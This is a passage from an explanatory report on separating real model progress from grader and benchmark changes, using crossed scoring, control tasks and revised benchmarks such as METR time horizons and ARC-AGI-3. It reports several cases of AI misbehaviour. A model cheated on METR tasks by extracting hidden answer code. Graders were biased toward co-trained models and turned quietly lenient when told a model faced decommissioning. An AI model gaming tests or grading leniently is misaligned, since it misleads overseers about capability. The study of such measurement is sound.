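The other system is RACE, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues built. One model both answers prompts and writes a rubric for each, and a small fixed judge applies the rubrics. RACE trains the model to answer better until too many groups of answers get nearly identical high scores. It then trains the model to write better rubrics, and goes back to training on answers once the rubrics stop improving.

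The evidence about the models comes from benchmarks outside the training loop. These benchmarks score every model in the comparison the same way, so a change in the system's own grader cannot directly raise the results. The table gives results for each paper's main model, which is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for J-Zero and EvoRS and an 8-billion-parameter one for RACE.

| System and benchmark | Before training | Trained with a fixed grader | Trained with a changing grader | Reported by |
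|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-Zero, 11 benchmarks with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 | Chu and colleagues |
| J-Zero, 3 open-ended benchmarks | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 | Chu and colleagues |
| EvoRS, WritingBench | 54.9 | 56.3 | 57.0 | Li and colleagues |
| EvoRS, CoSER (role play) | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.7 | Li and colleagues |
| RACE, 8 benchmarks with known answers | Not reported | 70.1 | 73.0 | Chen, Jiang and colleagues |

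J-Zero has the strongest evidence of improvement, because a program can check the answers on most of its benchmarks. However, Chu and colleagues used the benchmark averages to decide when to stop training, so the benchmarks were not locked tests. The gain was also much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average over both kinds of benchmark rose only from 30.6 to 31.7.

EvoRS has no answer keys, so its results depend on judge models. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges from different developers and found that EvoRS beat the other training methods under all three. They also checked for known tricks, using a list of categories that they fixed before comparing the methods and hid from the agent revising the grader. These tricks appeared in 7.7% of the original model's writing, 6.5% after training with EvoRS and 13.8% after training with a fixed rubric. The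 judges may share some weaknesses, but the scores rose while the tricks became rarer, which is reassuring.

RACE's results show that it trained a better model than its rivals did, but not how much the model improved, because the main comparison has no score from before training. RACE averaged 73.0, and its closest rival, EvoLM, averaged 71.3. EvoLM, introduced in *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, switches between training the answers and training the rubrics on a fixed schedule. The rivals' figures came from earlier reports, so some of the gap could be due to differences in how researchers ran the tests.

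### How much did updating the grader help?

The fixed-grader column shows how much the model gains from training without updates to the grader. Averaged over both kinds of benchmark, J-Zero's model gained 10.3 points with a changing Judge and 7.3 with a fixed one, so about 70% of the improvement did not require changing the Judge. The two versions improved almost equally for three rounds, then the one trained with the fixed Judge levelled off.

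*Verify by Doing* reports a similarly modest benefit. In Lin and colleagues' system, an AI agent attempts a task several times while an evaluator inspects the results, and both can revise their instructions between attempts. Letting the evaluator change raised the success rate from 35.4% to 37.0% on 600 office tasks and from 47.1% to 49.5% on 97 banking tasks. Results varied by about two points between runs, so either gain could be due to chance.

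EvoRS shows a larger effect in role play, along with a result that is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used the final, fully revised grader from the start of a new training run. The model scored 60.6 on CoSER, slightly below its score before training and well below the 65.7 it reached when the grader changed during training. On WritingBench, the final grader did no better than the simple rubric EvoRS had started from.

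The result suggests that each version of the grader suited the model at a particular stage. If the revisions had only made the grader more accurate, using the best version from the start should have worked at least as well. Matching the grader to the model's stage may be harmless, since teachers also set different exercises for beginners and advanced pupils. But the final grader's scores for the original model may be a poor measure of how good that model was.

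### Did the graders improve?

The evidence about the graders is weaker. Chu and colleagues tested J-Zero's Judge on RM-Bench, a fixed set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. This is good evidence that the Judge became less influenced by style. But RM-Bench, like other tests that only compare pairs of answers, cannot detect leniency.

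RACE's rubrics also did better on fixed tests. On RewardBench 2, they scored 49.2, compared with 46.0 for EvoLM's and 26.2 for rubrics from the same base model without this training. When GPT-5.4 replaced the small judge, RACE's rubrics still scored higher than EvoLM's, 65.7 to 63.4, so their advantage does not depend entirely on the judge used in training.

However, the way RACE trains its rubrics can reinforce ranking errors. When a rubric gives varied answers nearly the same score, the system stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and later rewards new rubrics for separating them more widely in the same order. If the old rubric gave two answers 0.82 and 0.80, a new one that gives them 0.90 and 0.60 earns the maximum reward, and one that reverses their order loses reward. But the old scores were nearly equal, so their order may have been wrong. If it was, training would reward new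 rubrics for repeating the mistake with a wider score gap.

Like Liu and colleagues, who studied fixed judges, Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that a grader's score on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how useful it is in training. A conventional reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, far above RACE's rubrics, but the model trained with it averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, the lowest of all the methods.

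Li and colleagues compare the EvoRS grader's scores with independent blind rankings of the model's own answers at several points in training. At most of these points, EvoRS agreed with the rankings better than the other methods did. This comes closer than a test on a fixed set of answers would to showing whether the grader works on the current model's output. But their main results don't include such a fixed test, so it is difficult to tell how the grader's first and last versions differ.

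Lin and colleagues also compared the evaluators more directly. They had the original and updated evaluators choose from the same collection of finished work, then ran the benchmark's official checks on the choices. The updated evaluator's choices passed more often. Because both evaluators chose from the same work, the difference must have come from the evaluator.

The main results for J-Zero, EvoRS and RACE don't show how the first and last graders each score the work of both the original and final models. J-Zero could make this comparison using the answers and Judges from its first and last rounds. RM-Bench can't replace it because it contains none of the Solver's answers, so it can't show whether the Judge has become more lenient towards them.

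## What does scoring old and new work with both graders reveal?

If the report-writing team has kept the old reports and can still run the old judge, it can use *crossed scoring*, in which both judges score both sets of reports. This produces four pass rates:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old reports | A | B |
| New reports | C | D |

The endpoint comparison uses only A (42%) and D (60%). With all four scores, the team can compare within a column to see the effect of changing only the reports, or within a row to see the effect of changing only the grader.

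### Splitting the 18 points

The team can get from A to D by changing the model first, which goes through C:

D − A = (C − A) + (D − C)

Here C − A is the model's part of the rise, measured by the old grader, and D − C is the grader's part, measured on the new reports. Changing the grader first goes through B instead:

D − A = (B − A) + (D − B)

Now B − A is the grader's part, measured on the old reports, and D − B is the model's part, measured by the new grader. Both sums are correct, but they can divide the same 18 points differently. The difference between the two estimates of the model's part is the *interaction*:

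I = (D − B) − (C − A)

Rearranging the terms gives I = (D − C) − (B − A), which is how much more the new grader raises the scores of the new reports than of the old ones. So a bigger improvement under the new grader and greater leniency toward the new model are two descriptions of the same number. Averaging the two orders would give a single split but hide the interaction.

Suppose the old judge passes 45.2% of the new reports. The meaning of the 18 points then depends on what share of the old reports the new judge passes. The table shows two possibilities.

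| | Similar leniency to both models | Large interaction |
|---|---|---|
| A: old reports, old grader | 42% | 42% |
| C: new reports, old grader | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| B: old reports, new grader | 57.7% | 46% |
| D: new reports, new grader | 60% | 60% |
| Model's part, by the old grader (C − A) | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Model's part, by the new grader (D − B) | 2.3 points | 14 points |
| Grader's part, on old reports (B − A) | 15.7 points | 4 points |
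| Grader's part, on new reports (D − C) | 14.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Interaction | −0.9 points | 10.8 points |

If the new judge passes 57.7% of the old reports, the model's gain is 2 or 3 points under either judge, and the new judge adds about 15 points whichever model wrote the reports. Nearly all of the rise then comes from the new judge's leniency, and the order in which the two changes are counted hardly matters.

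A small interaction like −0.9 is normal. If each judge has the same error rates on both models' reports, its score rises by the increase in q multiplied by its own t − f, so

I = (increase in q) × [(t − f for the new judge) − (t − f for the old judge)]

The old judge has a true-pass rate of 90% and a false-pass rate of 10%, so a gain of 3.2 points on its score means the share of acceptable reports rose from 40% to 44%. Given those shares, the new judge's two scores fit a true-pass rate of about 92% and a false-pass rate of about 35%. Its t − f is about 0.57, compared with 0.80 for the old judge, so the same improvement raises its score by less.

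The formula cannot explain an interaction of 10.8 points. Even if the new judge were perfect, its t − f would be only 1, so a 4-point increase in q could produce an interaction of at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points. If the new judge passes only 46% of the old reports, at least one of the judges must have different error rates on the two models' reports.

### Favouritism or better eyesight?

The new grader may be biased towards the new model, as a co-adapted grader would be, or it may credit real improvements that the old grader missed. For example, the retrained model might now present its evidence in tables, which the old rubric did not count as evidence.

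Both explanations can produce the same four pass rates. In each row below, the old judge passes 90% of the old model's acceptable reports and 10% of its unacceptable ones, while the new judge passes 94% and 14%. The rows differ only in the new model's reports and in how the judges grade them.

| Explanation | Acceptable new reports | Old judge's t and f on new reports | New judge's t and f on new reports |
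|---|---|---|---|
| New judge favours the new model | 44% | 90% and 10% | 94% and 33% |
| Old judge misses good new work | 57.5% | 71% and 10% | 94% and 14% |

The model has improved by 4 points under one explanation and by 17.5 under the other. Mixtures of the two would also fit the scores, and scoring more reports would not help tell them apart.

A grader may plausibly favour a model it has trained with. *False Frontiers* (2026) studies search agents that improve through a loop between a proposer and a solver. In the standard loop, agreement between the two rose above the solver's true accuracy, so some of the apparent progress was shared error. When feedback on each source came instead from solvers that had not trained on that source, agreement no longer exceeded true accuracy, and by the third round there was less than half as much false agreement as in the standard loop.

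Some methods may train the grader to prefer newer work. The rubric generator in *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains on pairs that set the model's current answers against its earlier ones, and it earns a reward when its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair correctly. If the current answer counts as the better one, this training teaches the grader to favor newer answers, which produces an interaction. That preference is justified only if the newer answers really are better.

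The absence of an interaction also does not prove that the model improved. In the case of similar leniency, both judges report a small gain, but a trick that works on both could produce that gain. If the share of acceptable reports had stayed at 40%, the old judge would only need to pass 15% of the new model's unacceptable reports, up from 10%, for its overall pass rate to reach 45.2%. Two judges gave high marks to Liu and colleagues' refusals with invented policies, so judges do share such errors.

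The crossed table therefore compares graders with each other and does not measure quality. To interpret an interaction, the team needs work whose quality it knows from another source. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), which had six evaluator models score five AI maths tutors, illustrates this limit. The evaluators' scores agreed little, which could have meant that the evaluators had different standards or that the tutors were too similar to tell apart. Largely on the basis of a separate human evaluation, the researchers concluded that the evaluators had different standards.

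### Two partial crossings

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) comes close to scoring old and new versions of a model with both old and new versions of its grader. In DynamicRubric, a rubric generator reads several of the model's answers to a prompt and writes yes-or-no criteria to tell them apart. A fixed verifier model applies the criteria. The generator and the answering model both start as copies of Qwen3-8B and take turns training.

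After training the model and the generator for one round each, the researchers compared different versions of the second round. They trained the generator further on either the original model's answers or the current model's. On benchmarks with known preferences, the generator improved more with the current model's answers, and further training on the original model's answers sometimes made it worse. They also trained the current model with either the previous generator or the updated one. The model improved on all four benchmarks of open-ended answers with the updated generator, and made smaller gains with the previous one.

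These comparisons separate the effects of the two updates on training. They can't show whether the generator became more lenient, because they don't show how the earlier and later generators would each score answers from both the earlier and later models.

The researchers had two outside judges score the same saved answers from the original and trained models. Both judges scored the trained model higher on all four benchmarks. The table shows two of these benchmarks.

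| Benchmark and judge | Original model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.5 | 67.1 | 28.6 |
| AlpacaEval2, GPT-4.1 | 22.7 | 67.1 | 44.4 |
| WildBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.4 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
| WildBench, GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 51.6 | 13.2 |

On WildBench, GPT-4.1 scored both models 21 or 22 points higher than DeepSeek did, but the gain from the first model to the second was nearly the same with either judge. If the researchers had scored the first model with DeepSeek and the second with GPT-4.1, they would have measured a gain of 35.2 points. With the judges reversed, they would have measured a loss of 7.7 points.

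On AlpacaEval2, the trained model scored higher than the original with both judges. The judges gave the trained model the same score but scored the original differently, so the measured improvement differed between them by 15.8 points, which is the interaction. Neither judge had supplied rewards during training, so a large interaction can appear even when nobody developed the grader alongside the model.

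One crossing in which the true rewards were known shows what an interaction can mean. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an AI agent must buy a product that matches a request. The true reward runs from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Their judge was a program that an AI model rewrote using clothing purchases with known rewards. They then froze the judge and used its scores and comments to improve an agent's program for buying other kinds of product. For comparison, they also improved an agent's program using a judge that followed a fixed rubric.

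The two programs were each developed with a different judge. In an auxiliary analysis, both judges scored the same 500 shopping attempts from each program. The judges' averages below are calculated from the errors that Teng and colleagues report.

| | Program developed with the fixed judge | Program developed with the evolved judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge's average score | 0.531 | 0.508 | −0.023 |
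| Evolved judge's average score | 0.672 | 0.688 | +0.016 |
| True average reward | 0.703 | 0.737 | +0.035 |

Each judge gave a higher score to the program it had helped develop. The program developed with the evolved judge was in fact better, so only the evolved judge ranked the two programs correctly. It also had a smaller average error than the fixed judge on both programs' attempts. Someone who saw only the judges' scores, however, would have good reason to suspect that both judges were biased.

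The fixed judge's main fault was giving too little credit for partial success. In one case, the agent bought a rug in the right colour and price range but the wrong size, for a true reward of 0.83. The fixed judge gave it 0.32, and the evolved judge gave it almost exactly 0.83. A program that gets most of the way to the goal more often will therefore gain little under the fixed judge. The evolved judge was too generous to complete failures. It gave the 15 failures by its own program an average of about 0.40, compared with 0.15 from the fixed judge.

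JET shows that an interaction can reflect a real improvement, but not how often it does. The evolved judge had learned from true rewards before it scored either program, and it stayed frozen afterwards. A judge that a team had adjusted to its own model's output would have had more opportunity to become biased towards that output. The two judges were also separate designs, not older and newer versions of the same one.

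Most crossings have no true rewards to check the graders against. The 2026 paper *Judging the Judges*, which is about training with rubrics and is unrelated to the 2024 paper of the same name, regraded models' saved answers to 3,931 health prompts. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GLM-5.3-Flash as the grader lowered the score of a model trained with GPT-4o's rewards from 33.5 to 28.5. The score of a model trained with DeepSeek-v3.1's rewards fell only from 33.8 to 33.2. This fits the idea that GPT graders favour models trained by other GPT graders, but the GLM grader might instead undervalue something the GPT-trained model does well.

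### Making the four scores comparable

The team should save the reports as well as their scores. New reports generated later from the old model would differ by chance, and perhaps also because the sources it searches had changed. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of AI doctors in simulated consultations, shows how useful saved outputs can be. Two replacement judges each rescored 2,520 of the test's saved outputs, and both ranked four underlying models in the same order as the original judge had. This was evidence that the ranking did not depend on the original judge, though not that any of the judges was right.

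It also needs the exact version of each grader, including everything the grader reads besides the report. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes recording, with each score, the version of the policies and evidence in force when the judge gave it. In *MisconceptDialogue*, the evaluators disagreed partly because they had received different context. Two of the judges differed by only 2.8 percentage points when they scored the work with the same context. If the team's old judge could read the source documents and its new one can't, the crossed table will also reflect that difference.

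Old and new reports should go to the grader mixed together in random order, as Campbell and Stanley advised for essays. This guards against changes the provider may make during the run. If the old reports all came first, such a change would affect only the new ones. Fatigue and comparison with the previous report aren't concerns for a judge model that marks each report separately.

The grader should not know which model wrote a report, or what depends on the result. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three judge models what would happen to the model they were evaluating, such as retraining or decommissioning. On average, all three became more lenient under every condition, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. That is about the size of the 3.2-point gain the report-writing team is trying to measure. One judge wrote out its reasoning and never mentioned this information in 4,560 judgments, so the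 team couldn't rely on reading a grader's reasoning to spot the problem.

*ActReview* (2026), which trains a model to write peer reviews, combined these precautions. GPT-5.4 had helped to build its training data, rewards and evaluation, so the researchers added Claude, which had no part in the training, as a grader. They hid which model had written each review and randomised the order. GPT-5.4, Claude and human judges gave similar results on 200 examples. The researchers say this makes favouritism by GPT-5.4 less likely but can't rule it out. Hiding the names also has limits, because a grader may respond to a model's style without knowing whose it is.

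Finally, the team should have each grader score some reports twice to measure how much its scores vary by chance. Without repeat scoring, the team can't tell how much of the disagreement between two graders comes from the change of grader. *Who Drifted* replaced one Gemini judge with another on about 1,500 items. The average correctness score moved by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two judges gave the same score to only 70% of the items. *MedEvoEval* had the original judge rescore 520 outputs to measure its chance variation.

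The 3.2-point gain under the old judge could also be sampling error. With 200 reports from each model, its 95% margin of error is nearly 10 points. The team would need more than 1,800 reports from each model to bring the margin down to 3.2 points, though fewer might be enough if both models wrote about the same topics. The interaction of 10.8 points is easier to detect because both judges score the same reports, so differences between the reports largely cancel. With 200 reports from each model, its margin could be as small as 5.6 points if the new judge passes every report the old judge passed.

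### Changing the model and the grader at different times

The team could avoid some of this work by changing the model and the judge a month apart. It would release the retrained model first and score it with the old judge, then introduce the new judge.

*DecoEvo* applies this separation to every update. The system has one skill for answering questions and another for writing rubrics. It accepts a change to the answering skill only if the score rises on the same questions with the same saved rubrics. It judges a change to the rubric-writing skill by two audits, never by the total score. In the first, an auditor checks whether the rubrics leave out something the task requires. In the second, the auditor chooses the better answer from each pair with nearly equal scores before it sees the rubric, and the system then tests the old and new rubric-writing skills on the same frozen pairs. A change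 must improve the results of at least one audit without making the other much worse.

A coupled version of DecoEvo, used for comparison, chose both kinds of change by the total score. With GPT-4o, the coupled version averaged 60.2 on five outside benchmarks, slightly below the model's score of 61.2 before any changes, while DecoEvo averaged 64.8. With two smaller Qwen models, the coupled version gained 0.5 and 0.2 points, and DecoEvo gained 3.0 with each. The auditor is the same underlying model as the system it audits, so it may miss some of the same problems, but the outside benchmarks used their own graders and criteria.

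For the report-writing team, however, staggering the changes would not be enough. The pass rate would rise from 42% to 45.2% with the new model and then to 60% with the new judge. Those figures would be the same whether the new judge was about equally lenient to both models or much more lenient to one, because the team hasn't scored the old reports with the new judge. It needs an overlap period in which both judges score the new reports as they arrive and the new judge also scores the saved old ones.

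### Control tasks

A team can't do crossed scoring if it has lost the old reports or the provider has withdrawn the old judge. It may still have scores for *control tasks*, which the intervention could not have affected. For example, if the intervention is a set of skills that the model uses only for financial reports, the model's legal reports could serve as controls. If the pass rate for legal reports also rises between the two dates, something other than the skills must have raised it, most likely the new judge.

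Subtracting the rise on the control tasks from the rise on the others estimates the model's contribution. If the controls behave like the old reports, their scores will rise by 15.7 points when leniency is similar, leaving 2.3 points for the model, and by only 4 points when there is a large interaction, leaving 14. Crossed scoring with the grader changed first would give the same figures. It has the same weakness, because work that lacks the new model's style cannot reveal a judge's bias toward that style.

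The control tasks also need about the same share of acceptable work as the tasks being evaluated. In the earlier scenario where only the judge changed, the pass rate rose by 18 points because 60% of the reports were unacceptable. On easier tasks where only 30% are unacceptable, the same change would add 9 points. A team that used these easier tasks as controls would attribute only 9 of the 18 points to the judge and wrongly credit the model with the other 9.

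Retraining makes good controls hard to find because it changes the weights used for everything the model writes. If the report-writing team's retraining also improved the legal reports, the rise in the control scores would include some real progress, and subtracting it would understate the model's gain. The team would do better to choose tasks that the retrained model doesn't perform, such as summaries written by an unchanged part of the system.

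## Can progress on public benchmarks be compared after the benchmark is revised?

A public benchmark is a shared set of tasks on which anyone can compare AI models. Publishers revise their benchmarks to repair faulty tasks or replace easy ones. If someone compares a new model's score on the current version with an old model's score on the previous one, they repeat the report-writing team's mistake with its 42% and 60%. Crossed scoring, in which both models are scored on both versions, would separate the change in the model from the change in the benchmark, but public records often lack at least one of the four scores.

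How hard it is to score older models on a revised benchmark depends on what changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a set of very difficult maths problems called FrontierMath. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two repairs from January 2026. Epoch fixed a fault in the grader and regraded the answers it had saved. It also corrected the wording of a problem, but it couldn't reuse answers to the faulty wording, so it had to give the new wording to every model that had scored over 10%. A change to the tasks therefore takes more work to check than a change to the marking, and it can't be checked at all if the provider has withdrawn the old model.

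### New tasks for the same models

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimates each model's *time horizon*. This is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks, mostly in software, to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on.

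METR estimated horizons on the new tasks for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Providers had withdrawn some of the others, and some would have needed major changes to the software that runs them. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes on the old tasks and 320 minutes on the new ones, a rise of 11% with no change in the model. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

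Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so it makes more sense to compare them by ratio than by difference. For three pairs of models, the table shows how many times longer the newer model's horizon is, calculated from METR's estimates. The last column shows the result of carelessly mixing estimates from the two sets of tasks.

| Older and newer model | Both on old tasks | Both on new tasks | Older model on old tasks, newer on new |
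|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.2 times | 5.3 times | 5.7 times |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) and GPT-5 | 16 times | 59 times | 25 times |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |

The gain between the two Claude models is nearly the same on the old and new tasks. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is large on both sets, but its size differs a great deal between them. For the last pair, the mixed comparison gives a bigger gain than either set does. These ratios are rough because the underlying estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old tasks and from 170 to 729 minutes on the new ones.

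The revised benchmark therefore still shows progress, but the rate is less certain. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the time it takes the horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new set measures a slightly different quantity. It still considers the new set better, partly because the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the other lengths are estimates.

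METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one. It tested three models on both the old and new tasks under both systems. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. On the new tasks, its horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. The new tasks therefore lengthened o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and 53% under Inspect. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and to chance variation between runs, and only a small share to the software. But two of the five models it compared on the old tasks, including o3, scored detectably worse under Inspect.

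### The same attempts, scored differently

The final step from a model's attempts to its time horizon is a statistical one. METR records whether each attempt passed and fits a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The horizon h is the task time at which p is one half, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) explained in March that its fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty made every curve a little too flat, which lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The 320-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 predates this correction, so the corrected figure could be as low as 256 minutes. METR could recalculate every model's horizon from its saved results, so this revision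 left no model without a corrected figure.

Even with the mistake corrected, a model can do strictly better work and receive a shorter horizon. In one test, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed its few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Its horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 9 hours. The failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and without them the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

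Opus 4.6's horizon also fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Training on the public tasks could cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the drop instead reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, since nearly all of it came from removing the five public tasks in one group, on which Opus 4.6 did especially well.

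How cheating is treated can matter far more than either of these choices. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon from the same runs under three rules.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
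|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model's behavior was the same. At a doubling time of 131 days, that much growth would take about 20 months.

Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that could also have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The two larger figures also far exceed the length of the longest task, which takes a person at most 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these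 tasks.

In its post on Sol, METR did not rescore earlier models under the other two rules, so only the standard rule allows a comparison with Opus 4.6. Under that rule, Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, slightly less than Opus 4.6's 12, so there is no sign of progress. But the interval for Sol runs from less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon to more than three times it. METR called none of its three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

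### An index with new ingredients

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines their results on several benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index, which it revised three times between June and September 2026. Version 4.1, released in June, introduced newer task sets and different weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For version 4.2, the firm added two tests, dropped a science test on which models had reached the ceiling, gave more weight to tests that developers cannot see, and changed its grading infrastructure (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Within days, it released version 4.3, which used a newer edition of one test of computer work and replaced a banking test with one about automating business tasks.

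OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out the day before version 4.2, so it has both older and newer scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the older scores, reporting that Astra scored the same as the model it replaced, apparently GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer scores come from Artificial Analysis.

| | Older index | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
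| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |

Sol and Astra have the same score on the older index, and Astra leads by 6 points on version 4.3. Comparing Sol's old score with Astra's new one would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had got worse by 8 points. Astra also trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 5 points on the older index but tied with it on the newer one.

Even with every cell filled, we still can't tell how much Astra improved on Sol. The new index may separate strong models better, or its mix of tasks may suit Astra. TNW reported that Astra had slipped on banking support, and version 4.3 no longer includes the banking test. Removing a test on which a model does badly raises its score relative to other models, even if its abilities are unchanged.

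As with Zhang and Yang's judges that weighted their criteria differently, no conversion from old totals to new ones can work, because Sol and Astra had the same old total but different new ones. Astra's 6-point lead is therefore specific to the tests in version 4.3. Finding out how far it reflects broader progress would require comparing the two models' results test by test. The series has apparently been revised again, since a gallery of models by Raschka uses the category weights of a version 5.0.

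### The same model under different working conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions. A model must discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with human players. The score also depends on the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it can use and what it remembers from one step to the next.

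ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports GPT-6 Astra's results under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for all models and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed, which in Astra's case keep its private reasoning between steps and condense long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

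These two scores also differ in how much reasoning Astra was set to do. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for about 36 points. With reasoning set to "none", they were 35.2% and 96.7%, a gap of 61.5 points. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two between settings may be due to chance.

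After Astra's launch, its 99.9% score was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW published the comparison without a caveat but later pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Missing |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

If ARC Prize's harness did not change between the two tests, 55 of the 92 points are a gain under equal conditions. The other 37 are the effect of the harness on Astra. They would count as progress over Sol only if the Provider Adapter had no effect on Sol's score, which is unlikely.

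OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested similar features with Sol in July, on the benchmark's public games. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the features turned on. Sol's missing Provider Adapter score would be about 33% if the features added the same 25 points to its official score, or about 22% if they nearly tripled it. In either case, Astra's gain under the Provider Adapter would be well over 60 points, more than under the Standard harness. These are only guesses, because Sol's score on the public games differed from its official score even without the features.

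A harness affects the work being graded, so this case resembles NAEP's altered test conditions more than a change of judge. Sol would have to play again to fill the missing cell, because regrading its saved games could not fill it.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which conditions are fairer. OpenAI argued that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It said the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Customers who use the model in OpenAI's own products do not face these limits. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The two scores measure the model under different conditions, and ARC Prize now publishes and labels them separately.

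The Standard harness may have another advantage for ranking models. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If that is right, models with very different scores under the Standard harness can all come close to 100% with enough help from a harness, which leaves their scores too close to rank them.

Published scores can also change without a new version of the test. TNW relayed a finding by *Fortune* that OpenAI had changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. One was the score of an older model, Sol, on the security benchmark ExploitBench, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score used a level of reasoning that OpenAI does not sell with Sol. This change made Astra's gain over Sol look smaller. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points, depending on the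 version of the model, the harness and the run. Anyone who compares scores across versions should therefore record when they copied each one.

### Corrected problems

Epoch AI found outright errors in FrontierMath, whereas in the cases so far neither version of the test was simply wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50.

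These counts limit how much of a rise the revision can explain. Suppose one model solved 24 of the original 50 problems (48%) and a later model solved 42 of the 43 in the revised set (about 98%), a rise of 50 points. The revision would help the older model most if it had failed all 19 faulty problems. It would then keep its 24 successes, and the 7 problems that Epoch removed would no longer count against it. Its score on the revised set would be 36 out of 43 (84%) if it solved all 12 corrected problems, or 24 out of 43 (56%) if it solved none of them. Under that assumption, between 14 and 42 of the 50 points would come from the later model being better.

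Rescoring the older model would replace this range with a measurement. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* collects posts in which Epoch reports doing this for some earlier models, including recent versions of Claude Opus. Scores rose, while the order of the models stayed broadly the same. The old scores were therefore misleadingly low, and part of any jump from the old set to the new one comes from the corrections. The stable order suggests that the errors had not favoured particular models much, but it doesn't show whether the gaps between models changed.

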